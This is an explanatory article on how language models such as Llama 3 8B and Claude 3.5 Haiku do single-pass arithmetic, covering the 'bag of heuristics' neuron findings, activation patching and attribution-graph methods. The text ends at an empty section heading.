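# Bags of heuristics in language-model arithmetic

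## How a language model adds in a single pass, and what a clean algorithm would be

A large language model can answer a simple arithmetic problem without writing out any steps. Given the prompt "226 − 68 =", Llama 3 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters that Meta released in 2024, produces 158 as the next piece of text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced the model's answers mostly to a large number of partial rules, which they called a "bag of heuristics". One of these rules favours any result between 150 and 180. No single rule determines the answer, but their small effects add up to make 158 the most likely output. The model shows little sign of borrowing or carrying between columns, as a child would.

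Researchers disagree about how to interpret the bag of heuristics. It may be an accident of training. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that models may pick up simple strategies early and then keep reinforcing them. Or it may be what computer scientists call boundedly optimal, meaning the best program for the machine it runs on, in this case one that can do many computations at once but only in a fixed number of steps.

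Most of the evidence comes from mid-sized models released between 2019 and 2024, doing arithmetic on small whole numbers in a single pass, meaning one run of the network from the prompt to the next piece of text. It doesn't show what the strongest models of 2026 can do when they write out their working or use a calculator.

### From prompt to answer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary, and its builders decide how to split numbers into them. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, list models that split every number into single digits (Llama 1 and 2), models that cut long numbers into groups of three from the left (GPT-4), and models with no clear system, such as GPT-3, where 710 might have its own token and 711 might not. Llama 3 has one token for every integer from 0 to 999, and Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic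 Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, explain that this makes it well suited to this kind of study. "226 − 68 =" is four tokens and 158 is a fifth. The model receives 226 as a single token, so it had to learn any information it has about the number's digits. It also has to produce all three digits of the answer at once.

The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3 8B). Each layer has two parts that read the vector and add to it. The running representation at each position is called the residual stream.

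The first part, attention, moves information between positions. Each position can receive information from itself and earlier positions but not from later ones, so the position of 226 has no information about the 68 that follows. Only the positions from 68 onward can hold the whole problem, and the model produces its answer at the last one, the equals sign. In Llama 3 8B, Nikankin and colleagues found one attention unit that copies the first number to that last position, another that copies the operator and a third that copies the second number.

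The second part is a feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. It consists of thousands of neurons, and its arithmetic is simple enough to write down. If x is the running representation, then

output = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ, where hᵢ = σ(x · kᵢ).

Each neuron has a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, both fixed after training. The product x · kᵢ measures how well the current input matches the neuron's pattern, and σ is a function that keeps weak matches near zero. The neuron then adds its value vector to the running representation in proportion to the match. (Llama 3 multiplies two such matches together to get hᵢ, but the sum has the same form.)

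This picture comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, which studied ordinary prose rather than arithmetic. They sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model and asked graduate students to look for patterns in the text that activated each one. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. One neuron responded to text ending in "substitutes", another to text ending in a range of times. A typical input activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction for the next token differed from that of every individual neuron in it. These blocks therefore add up many weak detectors when processing English too, and it would be odd if they handled numbers in an entirely different way.

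After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a logit (a raw score) for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. A neuron whose value vector points towards 158 raises the logit of 158, while one whose value vector points towards all the numbers from 150 to 180 raises about thirty logits together.

Each run of the model produces one token, using only the trained weights and the text of the prompt (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). A run contains no loop, so the model uses the same 32 layers for 2 + 2 as for 226 − 68 and cannot take longer over a harder problem.

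A model that writes out its steps is not limited to the computation in a single pass. If it first writes "6 and 7 make 13, carry 1", the next pass can read the carry, and the model can extend the computation by writing more steps. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) examines this kind of written reasoning on four- and six-digit sums. Letting a model use a calculator changes the task even more. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested models on sums of up to 100 digits, and only a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code stayed close to 100% accuracy. It usually wrote a short Python script, and its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from miscopying the result.

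### Three ways to do a sum

The crudest method is a stored table of answers memorized from the training data, such as 226 − 68 = 158. A table for adding any two numbers below 1,000 needs a million entries, and each additional digit multiplies that by a hundred. A model with billions of parameters might have room for such a table, but the entries would first have to appear in its training data.

The clean alternative is the carry algorithm, which works from the last digit to the first. If a and b are the digits in a column and c is the carry coming in, the algorithm writes down (a + b + c) mod 10, the last digit of the column's total, and carries a 1 to the left if the total is ten or more. Subtraction works the same way with borrowing. In 226 − 68, the ones column borrows to give 16 − 8 = 8, the tens column is then 1 − 6 and borrows to give 11 − 6 = 5, and the hundreds column has 1 left,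 so the answer is 158. The same short rule works for every column and for numbers of any length, but the columns must be worked in order because each may need a carry from the one to its right. A change of one in the last place can therefore alter every digit of the answer. For example, 444 + 555 is 999, but 445 + 555 is 1,000.

Three columns need only three such steps, and Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, so depth alone does not rule the method out. Bie and colleagues note that exact addition is generally within the reach of modern architectures. The format makes the method awkward, because the model would have to recover the digits from tokens that do not display them, carry from right to left, and then pack the result into one token. Even a model that writes one digit at a time normally has to begin with the leading digit, which depends on all the others. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*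 (2023), a small network trained on three-digit sums did poorly with answers in the usual order, but learned addition perfectly from about 2,500 examples when the digits of the answers were reversed.

An ensemble of partial rules has no such order, so the rules can run in parallel. For 226 − 68, suppose one rule adds a point to every number from 150 to 180, another to every number ending in 8, and a third to every number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two rules leave 158, 168 and 178 tied with two points each, and the third gives 158 the highest score. None of these rules requires the full answer beforehand. The range rule needs only the rough sizes of 226 and 68, and the last-digit rule needs only the 6 and the 8. If the rules are precise enough and cover every case, such an ensemble is also perfectly accurate, so a high score on short sums doesn't distinguish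 it from the carry algorithm.

Other evidence might:

| | Stored table | Carry algorithm | Ensemble of partial rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums absent from training | Fails, or gives the answer to a similar sum | Works, given enough steps | Works where the rules reach |
| Typical error | The answer to another sum | One column off after a missed carry | Right in some respects (last digit), wrong in others (size) |
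| Effect of removing a part | A few sums vanish, the rest survive | Every sum that needs the step fails | Many sums get a little worse, mainly those that fit the rule |

The first row is strong evidence against a memorized table. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports 80.2% accuracy on three-digit addition and 94.2% on three-digit subtraction. A search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The search covered just two ways of writing each problem, so it missed some, but hardly enough to explain that accuracy. Some answers do show signs of memorization. GPT-3 correctly gave 99999999 as the sum of 12345678 and 87654321, which appears all over the internet. According to *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021), it gave the same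 answer when the second number lost its final digit, although the correct total was then 21111110.

Errors are harder to interpret. Singh and Strouse tested GPT-3.5 on sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers. When the answer had more digits than either number, accuracy fell to 8.25%, and in nearly every failure the model got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. They took this consistency as a sign that the model was using some underlying algorithm rather than fuzzy matching to remembered sums, but a collection of fixed rules could also produce consistent errors. Accuracy also showed no clear trend with the number of carries, though one would expect a trend if the procedure risked an error at each carry.

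Bie and colleagues found a different pattern in leading models from 2025, which they prompted for only the answer. Many errors came at "close carries", columns that add up to 9, where the model carried anyway, or to 10, where it failed to carry. The chance of a correct answer often fell roughly as (1 − p)ⁿ, where n is the number of close carries and p is a fixed risk of error on each. This pattern could come from a carry procedure with an unreliable step, or equally from a model that estimates whether the lower digits produce a carry and gets it wrong near the threshold. Answers this long also take many passes, one per token, so they are only indirect evidence about a single pass. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to intervene on the model itself, as in the last row of the table.

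### How researchers look inside

The main tool is activation patching, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes as overwriting part of a model's internal activity during one run with activity saved from a run on a different input, then observing how the output changes. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) gives a clear example. Suppose, for illustration, that the saved run is on 120 + 233 and the current run is on 415 + 310. Overwriting the running representation at the last position at any layer up to 16 never produces the saved sum's answer. From layer 17 on, the same operation makes the model answer 353 instead of 725, and it worked every time in Yan's tests. This shows that the information that determines the answer has reached the last position by layer 17.

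Ablation means switching a component off or, to disturb the rest of the network less, holding it at its average value. Yan switched off attention in every layer from 18 up, and the model still solved at least 99.9% of the sums it had solved before. When attention was switched off from layer 17 up, accuracy fell to about zero.

Faithfulness turns ablation round and asks how much of the model's performance survives when only a chosen set of components works normally. Nikankin and colleagues define it as

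F = (NL(chosen set) − NL(nothing)) / (NL(whole model) − NL(nothing)),

where NL is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token, and "nothing" means that every component sits at its average. Their set of components for arithmetic in Llama 3 8B scored 0.96. This does not mean that the set gets 96% of sums right. If the correct answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong one has 20, the ratio is a healthy 0.95 and the model still answers wrongly.

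A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from the model's running representation. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes to pick the answer from 1,000 candidates. The probes succeeded only at the last position and only from about layer 16 on, which is where Yan later located the change by patching. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

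The logit lens is cruder but needs no training. It applies the model's final conversion into logits to an intermediate layer, which shows what the model would answer if it stopped there. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third at the word "Tower" in layer 20. Because later layers may overwrite this result, Lincroft and colleagues pair the lens with patching. Researchers also apply the lens to a single neuron's value vector to see which answers the neuron promotes.

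### Where the sum happens

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, were the first to apply these methods to arithmetic in general-purpose language models. They mainly studied GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, giving it two worked examples followed by a question such as "How much is 11 plus 7?" They ran the model on two questions that differed only in their numbers, patched one component at a time from the first run into the second, and measured how far the probabilities shifted from the second question's answer toward the first's.

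The first MLP mattered at the positions of the two numbers, as expected, since the questions differ there. At the last position, attention mattered in layers 11 to 18, and the MLPs mattered around layer 20. This suggested that attention brings the numbers to the end of the prompt and the later MLPs compute the result.

But a late MLP might matter only because it passes along the numbers in the question. To rule this out, Stolfo and colleagues chose pairs of questions with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Patching a component across such a pair should still have an effect if the component carries the numbers in the question, but almost none if it carries only the result, because patching then replaces 32 with 32. Attention had much the same profile as before, but the share of the total MLP effect (on a logarithmic scale) that came from late MLPs at the last position fell from 40.2%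 to 4.4%. The same drop appeared in three other models, though one of them, LLaMA 7B, splits numbers into digits and could be tested only on single-digit answers.

The pattern also seems specific to calculation. When GPT-J only had to find a number in the prompt ("Paul has…"), the share of the late MLPs was 8.7%, and for factual questions such as capitals it was 4.2%. In Pythia 2.8B, the late site was almost absent for sums with three numbers. It emerged after Stolfo and colleagues trained the model on these sums, which raised its accuracy to about 40%.

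By 2023 it was fairly clear where in these models a short sum becomes an answer, but not how the MLPs compute it, because patching a whole block treats thousands of neurons as one object. A table of memorized sums, a compact carry procedure spread over several layers, and a collection of many partial rules could all sit in the same place and pass the same tests. Different models might also use different methods there. Nikankin and colleagues warn that a model that processes numbers digit by digit, as in school arithmetic, might work differently from Llama 3.

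## Llama 3 8B: single neurons that each recognise one number pattern

To find out how the late MLPs compute the answer, Nikankin and colleagues repeated the patching one neuron at a time, then looked at what made each important neuron fire.

The researchers studied four general-purpose models without training them further on arithmetic, and focused on Llama 3 8B. Every prompt has the form "226 − 68 =", with one of the four basic operators between two numbers from 0 to 300, and the answer has to fit in one token. Division keeps only the whole part, so 45 ÷ 4 is 11. Unlike Stolfo and colleagues, they gave the model no worked examples, so that their search wouldn't pick up components that only process the examples.

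On these prompts Llama 3 8B gets 97% of additions right, 96% of subtractions, 92% of divisions and 84% of multiplications. The search used 100 problems per operator to find the important components and another 100 to check them. It included only problems that the model solves, so the findings mainly explain how the model gets answers right.

### From whole layers to single neurons

Suppose the model is working on 226 − 68, and the researchers overwrite one component with its activity from 21 + 17. If the component matters, 158 should become less likely and 38 more likely. The score for each component is

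E = ½ [ (P′(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P′(158)) / P′(158) ],

where P is a probability before the change and P′ the same probability after it. A component scores 1 if replacing it halves the probability of 158 and doubles that of 38.

Very few attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) scored highly. Six were enough for each of addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20. Together with the MLPs, these heads form the circuit whose faithfulness averages 0.96 and is lowest for multiplication, at 0.90.

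The three attention heads that serve all four operators only copy information to the equals sign. When Nikankin and colleagues blocked everything that could have reached a number's position from earlier positions, the circuit worked as well as before. The copied information therefore concerns individual tokens, and the model must combine the two numbers afterwards, as the probes had suggested.

The first MLP has neurons that respond to properties of a single number. Neuron 7101 fires for numbers above 100, neuron 8969 for numbers that end in 8, and neuron 6206 for numbers near 17 or 170. The model has therefore marked 226 as above 100 and 68 as ending in 8 before they reach the equals sign.

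From layer 16 on, most neurons hardly affect the answer. Faithfulness stayed high when the researchers kept only the 200 most important neurons in each layer, about 1.5% of them, and held the rest at their average values. Over 16 layers, this gives 3,200 neurons per operator. Each operator needs its own analysis because the sets differ, with an average overlap of 54% (neurons in both sets divided by neurons in either set).

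There are 45,451 subtractions with operands up to 300 and no negative result, far more than the 3,200 neurons. The model therefore can't use a separate neuron for each problem, and each neuron has to be used for many problems.

### Five types of pattern

To see which problems a neuron responds to, Nikankin and colleagues plotted its activity on a grid, with the first operand on one axis and the second on the other. Many grids showed recognisable patterns, which the researchers sorted into five types of heuristic.

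| Type | When the neuron fires | Example from Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result lies in an interval | Layer 24, neuron 12439: results from 150 to 180, in subtraction |
| Modulo | An operand or the result leaves a certain remainder | Layer 30, neuron 9988: multiples of 13, in multiplication |
| Digit pattern | Certain digits stand in certain places | Layer 16, neuron 360: second operand ends in 8, in subtraction |
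| Identical operands | The two operands are equal | Layer 30, neuron 8806: promotes 0, in subtraction |
| Multi-result | The result is one of two to four unrelated numbers (division only) | Layer 24, neuron 9306: 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

Some of these neurons follow their pattern very closely. For example, the ten numbers that neuron 9988 promotes most are all multiples of 13: 585, 936, 546, 637, 975, 455, 910, 819, 715 and 364.

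A neuron's effect depends on both its activity and its value vector, which determines what the neuron adds. In a *direct* heuristic, such as neuron 12439, the activity depends on both operands and the value vector promotes answers that fit. In an *indirect* heuristic, the activity depends on one operand, and the value vector often contains nothing that looks like an answer. Neuron 360 fires when the second operand ends in 8, but the numbers it promotes most are 369, 271 and 761, which have no obvious connection to that pattern. This makes sense because the answer's last digit also depends on the last digit of the first operand. Later layers presumably combine the two.

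The bag therefore has some internal order. Indirect heuristics prepare information that direct heuristics in later layers use to promote particular answers. "Unordered" fairly describes the final step, which adds up these contributions, but not every step before it.

### 226 − 68 worked through

When the model computes 226 − 68 = 158, neuron 8969 in the first layer responds to 68 because it ends in 8, and neuron 7101 responds to 226 because it exceeds 100. Attention copies the two numbers to the equals sign. In layer 16, neuron 360 fires because the second operand ends in 8. In layer 24, neuron 12439 fires because the difference lies between 150 and 180, and its value vector raises the logits of numbers in that range. Neuron 8806 should not fire, because the operands differ. Neuron 1647 in layer 29 responds to results divisible by 8, so it should not fire for 158 either.

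Neuron 12439 can respond to the size of a result that the model hasn't yet produced because a rough difference is enough, and a single neuron can get that from the sizes of the operands. Each neuron in Llama 3 multiplies two matches together. In a simplified example, the first match measures (a − b) − 150 and the second measures 180 − (a − b), where a and b are the operands. Both are positive only when the difference lies between 150 and 180. For 226 − 68, the matches are 8 and 22, so the product is 176, not far below its maximum of 225 at a difference of 165. Below 150, the function σ keeps the first match near zero. Above 180, the product turns negative, and the neuron pushes down the numbers from 150 to 180. Real neurons are messier, but the example shows that a range rule can work without any digits or carries.

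The neuron's effect on the answer is also a simple product. Leaving aside a rescaling step at the end of the network, a neuron with activity h and value vector v changes the logit of a number t by

h × (v · uₜ),

where uₜ is the vector that the model uses to score t. A range neuron such as 12439 boosts many answers at once, so 158 also needs boosts from neurons of other types.

Each of these boosts can be small, because adding to the gap between two logits multiplies the odds. A token whose logit exceeds another's by g is e^g times as likely. Suppose 158 and 168 would otherwise have equal logits, and twenty neurons each raise 158's logit relative to 168's by 0.2. One neuron would make 158 only 1.2 times as likely as 168, but all twenty produce a gap of 4 and make it about 55 times as likely.

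### How a neuron gets its label

With 3,200 neurons per operator, Nikankin and colleagues needed an automatic way to match neurons to heuristics. For example, 4,216 of the 45,451 subtractions have a result between 150 and 180. To test a neuron for this heuristic, the procedure measures its activity on every subtraction and multiplies it by the logit that the neuron's value vector gives the correct answer. It then selects the 4,216 subtractions with the highest products. If at least 60% of them have results between 150 and 180, the neuron is labelled "result between 150 and 180". For indirect heuristics, the procedure ranks problems by activity alone.

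The procedure repeats this for every neuron and every candidate pattern, and a neuron can have several labels. The procedure gave at least one label to 91% of the important neurons.

That figure is less impressive because the researchers tried many patterns. For the modulo type, they used eleven divisors between 2 and 15, which give 83 possible remainders. They tested each remainder on both operands and on the result, making 249 candidates, not counting ranges or digit patterns. They dropped other divisors, such as 12 and 14, because no neuron matched them. The multi-result type is even more flexible, because the procedure builds its set of numbers from the neuron's own top problems.

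The 60% threshold is also much harder to reach by chance for some patterns than for others. A neuron with no connection to the result would score about 9% on the range from 150 to 180, because 9% of subtractions fall there, so a score of 60% is strong evidence. But another candidate range, 0 to 100, contains 56% of subtraction results, so the same neuron would score about 56% on it. It would score about 50% on "the first operand is even". For these patterns, a neuron needs only a slight tendency to match the pattern to be labelled with it. The researchers had no independent record of what the neurons do, so they chose the threshold by estimating false matches and misses by hand. The 91% would be easier to interpret if we also knew the share of unimportant neurons that pass the same tests.

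Even a well-supported label can be an imprecise description of a neuron. Neuron 9208 in layer 31 has three labels for addition: results from 240 to 270, results from 250 to 300, and results with a 5 in the tens place. The ten numbers it promotes most are exactly those from 250 to 259, so "the 250s" would describe it better than any of the three. Neuron 1647 has the label "divisible by 8", but the ten numbers it promotes most are all divisible by 16, which is one of the divisors the researchers dropped.

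Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that people chose the five types, and that people tend to impose their own categories on what they study. The same activity might fit another scheme equally well, and other studies describe many of these patterns as periodic waves. The 9% of neurons without a label may implement heuristics of a type that nobody has identified, or they may do something else.

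This objection counts against the five types more than against the larger conclusion. However the neurons are classified, many important ones respond to narrow numerical patterns, and each covers only part of the problem. Some of these patterns also don't fit column arithmetic, since a carry algorithm would not need to detect multiples of 13 or results between 150 and 180. A neuron for operands that end in 8 would fit either explanation, because a carry algorithm has to read last digits.

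More fundamentally, single neurons may not be worth naming, since one neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs. Work from late 2026 is encouraging. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activity separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. Cammarata grants that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one thing, and deciding whether neuron 9208 stands for a range or a tens digit raises much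 the same difficulty.

### Switching the neurons off

A label describes what a neuron responds to. To test whether the model also needs the neurons with a given label, Nikankin and colleagues set them all to zero, one heuristic at a time. For each heuristic, such as "the first operand is even", they tested the model on 100 problems that fit it, as 226 − 68 does, and 100 that don't. Accuracy on the problems that fit fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%. For most heuristics, it fell less on the problems that don't fit.

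The same neurons are silenced in both sets of problems, so the number of neurons removed can't explain the difference. But the labelling explains part of it. A neuron gets a label because it is most active on the problems that fit, and silencing a neuron has more effect when it is active. The experiment shows that these neurons matter where they fire, but it is weaker evidence that "the first operand is even" correctly describes what they do.

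With a heuristic's neurons silenced, the model still solved about two-thirds of the problems that fit that heuristic. Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons. Many neurons don't respond to some of the problems they should, so silencing them doesn't affect those problems. Each problem also draws on several unrelated heuristics, and the others still promote the correct answer. If every problem instead relied on a single borrow step, nothing else would compensate when that step was silenced.

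In a second experiment, the researchers listed every heuristic that fits each problem's operands and correct answer, then switched off the neurons that best match those heuristics. As a control, they switched off the same number of neurons chosen at random from those matched to heuristics that don't fit the problem. Accuracy dropped far more when they switched off the neurons with fitting heuristics. Because the control neurons were also important for arithmetic, the larger drop shows that the heuristic labels, though rough, predict which neurons a given problem depends on.

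The same methods gave similar results on Llama 3 70B and, with a weaker effect, on two older models, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. The older models are also poor at arithmetic. Pythia solves 4% of the subtraction problems and GPT-J solves 9%. They solve 75% and 64% of the division problems, but half of those have the answer 0. Since the search uses only solved problems, it explains a small part of what the older models do with subtraction.

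Neither experiment rules out a carry procedure, because one that used a separate neuron for each digit would also fail on some problems and still solve others. The stronger evidence against carrying is what the neurons recognise, especially the ranges and the unusual remainders.

### Why some answers come out wrong

A bag of heuristics could fail on a problem because too few rules apply to it, or because the rules that do apply add too little support for the correct answer. In the second case, a neuron for even first operands might respond to most even numbers but not to 226, or its value vector might barely raise the correct answer's logit.

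Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B solved with 50 that it didn't. The failed problems had more matching neurons on average, which counts against the idea that the model fails because it lacks neurons that match those problems. They then multiplied each neuron's activity by the logit that its value vector gives the correct answer, and added up the results. The total was slightly higher for the solved problems.

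So weak support for the correct answer seems the more likely cause, but the difference was small and the sample was only 100 problems. The total also leaves out support for wrong answers. The model answers 158 only if 158 has more support than every other number, so it can fail even when 158 has plenty of support, if 168 has a little more. A better test would measure the gap in support between the correct answer and the one the model gave.

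Failed problems have more matching neurons than solved ones, so some neurons whose labels match a problem evidently do little to help solve it. If every match helped, the model should do better on problems with more matches.

### The same sums in words and code

The results so far are for calculations written in symbols, but Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the same calculation changes with the wording. Naganna and colleagues gave it 2,520 multiplications in three formats, and it solved 96.9% of them as Python code, 75.4% as symbols and 65.3% as word problems. Either the model uses different neurons in each format, or it uses the same ones with varying success.

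To decide between these, they ranked the late neurons separately for each format in Llama 3 8B and two smaller Llama models. The rankings agreed best when they kept only the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and agreement declined as they added more. This suggests that the formats share a core set of neurons, while other neurons are more specific to one format.

They then held every late neuron outside the shared set at its average. With sets based on the top 100 to 500 neurons per layer, performance on addition and subtraction stayed close to the full model's. Performance fell quickly when they removed only the shared neurons, but changed little when they removed the same number of random neurons. Attention and the earlier layers stayed intact throughout, so the result covers only the last stage of the calculation.

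Naganna and colleagues looked for calculations that the model solved in one format but failed in another. They copied the activity of the shared neurons at the last position from the successful run into the failed one and changed nothing else. Copying the activity of about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions, and 80 to 85% of failed multiplications. For division, the correction rate was about 90% when the activity came from word problems, but less stable when it came from code. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none of the failures.

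The transplant shows that the same late neurons can write the answer in all three formats. When the model fails, the problem seems to be the input these neurons receive. The transplant is not separate evidence for heuristics, though, because the transplanted activity comes from a run that already solved the same calculation and would carry the correct answer whatever method produced it.

Naganna and colleagues also repeated the labelling with finer categories, such as "result range" and "operand modulo", and the results bear on the objection to the five types. Averaged over the four operators, only 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama 3 8B got exactly the same categories in all three formats. The overlap is still far above chance. For addition, 53.9% matched exactly, compared with 5.2% when the researchers shuffled the labels. But a neuron's labels often change between formats even though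 its weights stay the same. Many neurons also have several labels. When the sums were in symbols, the 784 shared neurons for addition received 808 digit-pattern labels for the result alone. For division, only 424 of 768 shared neurons got any label.

An earlier workshop paper seems to suggest the opposite. In *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024) argued that Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, changes its method depending on the form of the sum. They call a model stable if the circuits it uses for any two versions of a task differ by no more than a set amount ε, and they call a larger difference a phase transition.

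They varied the number of digits in each operand from one to eight, which gives 64 kinds of addition, and patched the attention heads for each kind. The results fell into three groups: operands of equal length, sums where one operand has a single digit, and everything else. The important heads were similar within each group but differed sharply between groups. The model also did better when the longer number came first.

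The two studies disagree less than it sounds. Naganna and colleagues varied the wording and kept the numbers below 1,000, while Sun and colleagues varied the length of the numbers and kept the wording fixed. They also looked at different parts of the network. Sun and colleagues patched only attention heads because they assumed that attention manipulates the numbers and MLPs mainly store facts. In Llama 3 the roles are nearly reversed, with attention fetching the numbers and the MLPs doing the arithmetic. If Gemma works similarly, longer numbers could change which heads do the fetching without changing the calculation. They could also change the calculation itself. Distinguishing these possibilities would take neuron-level patching on longer sums, which neither study attempted.

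## Claude 3.5 Haiku: a rough estimate and an exact last digit

The Llama experiments show what single neurons respond to but little about how one rule feeds into the next. In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers that trace those connections for one sum, 36 + 59, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model it had released the previous October. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) develops the method and applies it to the sum. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines where else the model uses the same parts.

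"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers, it estimates the size of the answer along one path and works out the exact last digit along another. Neither path is enough to give the answer on its own.

### A stand-in for the model

Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the output of Haiku's MLPs, and traced its units instead of Haiku's own neurons, many of which they expected to mix unrelated concepts. The network has 30 million of these units, called features. Training penalises it for using many features at once, so only about 235 are active on a typical token, and each is more likely to represent something recognisable. A feature reads the running representation at one layer and can write to that layer and every later one. The researchers call Haiku with these features in place of its MLPs a replacement model.

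The imitation is imperfect, with a normalised error of about 22%. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add the missing part back as a fixed correction. They also keep attention as it was in the original run. The replacement model then gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt, though it may compute that output differently.

With those parts fixed, the rest is easy to trace. A feature with activity a adds a × w to the input of a later feature, where w is the strength of the connection between them on that prompt. The later feature's total input is the sum of these contributions. The researchers draw the contributions as arrows running from the prompt, through the features, to the possible answers, and call the result an attribution graph. The full graph is far too large to read, so they drop about nine-tenths of its nodes, which loses about 20% of the behaviour it explains.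 They then group similar features by hand.

To label the features involved in addition, Ameisen and colleagues ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activity at the equals sign on a grid, much as Nikankin and colleagues had done for neurons. This worked better than the usual method of reading passages of text in which a feature is active. A feature that depends on one operand appears as a horizontal or vertical stripe, one that depends on the sum appears as a diagonal stripe, and one that depends on both last digits appears as a regular grid of dots.

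The plot shows which of these 10,000 sums the feature responds to. The researchers needed it because, working from text alone, they had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" when it responded only to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

### Two paths to 95

In the graph for 36 + 59, the two main paths run side by side:

| | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| One number | Add something near 57 | Add something ending in 9 |
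| Both numbers | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
| Sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The figures in the "Rough size" column are approximate labels for ranges, so they don't exactly match the numbers in the problem. The two paths meet in a feature for sums ending in 95, and the model answers 95. Ameisen and colleagues also found a third path of intermediate precision, which Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, leaves out.

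The middle row contains what the researchers call lookup-table features. The one for 6 and 9 works like an entry in the addition table that children memorise. Ameisen and colleagues give a short proof that a feature of this kind can't go straight from the two numbers to "the sum ends in 5", so the lookup step is needed.

Suppose a feature receives u(a) from the first number and v(b) from the second, and fires when the total is positive. If it detects sums of 5, it must fire for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, so

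u(1) + v(4) > 0 and u(2) + v(3) > 0.

Adding the two lines and regrouping gives

[u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)] > 0.

At least one of the brackets must be positive, so the feature also fires for 1 + 3 or for 2 + 4, which add up to 4 and 6. But it can detect a single pair by firing only when both numbers are present. A feature in a later layer can then combine all the pairs that give the same last digit. The researchers found this arrangement in the model, where the "ends in 5" feature receives input from features for pairs such as 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. The size path also needs a middle step for the same reason. A feature that fired for both 36 + 56 and 56 + 36 would also have to fire for 36 + 36 or 56 + 56, and neither sum is close to 92.

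The proof covers only units that add their inputs before applying a threshold. Neurons in Llama 3 multiply two sums of their inputs together, which lets one neuron pick out results between 150 and 180 in a single step. Lookup-table features may therefore be less necessary in other models.

### Why an estimate and a last digit are enough

Numbers that end in 5, such as 85, 95 and 105, are ten apart. An estimate of 92 is 3 away from 95, 7 from 85 and 13 from 105, so 95 is the closest.

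A rough estimate and an exact last digit are enough to determine any sum, as long as the estimate is off by less than 5. Other numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 away from the true sum, so the true sum is the one closest to the estimate. If the estimate is off by between 5 and 15, the closest number with the right last digit is 10 above or below the true sum, and the answer is wrong by exactly ten. The model doesn't have to search for the closest number. For 36 + 59, the size and last-digit features together give 95 the most support.

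This procedure has no carry step. In column addition, 6 + 9 = 15 produces a carry, which turns 3 + 5 = 8 into 9. Here the estimate puts the answer in the 90s because it uses the approximate sizes of 36 and 59, not just their tens digits. A number in the thirties plus a number in the fifties can be anything from 80 to 98, which includes both 85 and 95, so the estimate needs some information about the ones digits, but not their exact values.

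Suppose the model sorted the numbers from 0 to 99 into 20 groups of five and treated each number as the middle of its group. Each number would be off by at most 2 and the sum by at most 4, which is close enough for the last digit to determine the exact answer. The model would need 500 entries, 400 for pairs of groups and 100 for pairs of last digits, while a table of every sum would need 10,000. The real features overlap and vary in width, so 500 is only an illustration.

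Haiku gets all 10,000 sums right, so on this account its estimate is always close enough. Ameisen and colleagues also studied a small 18-layer research model, which has the same families of features in a less precise form. It gets 98.6% of the sums right and about 140 wrong, and they suggest that the imprecision may be why. If so, many of the wrong answers should be off by exactly ten.

Column addition can also produce an error of ten, since a missed carry turns 95 into 85. The direction of the error is more informative. If a procedure goes wrong only at the carry, missing a needed carry makes the answer ten too low, and adding an unneeded one makes it ten too high. Such a procedure can't give 105 for 36 + 59, or 76 for 32 + 54, but a poor estimate can be too high or too low on any sum.

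### Changing the features

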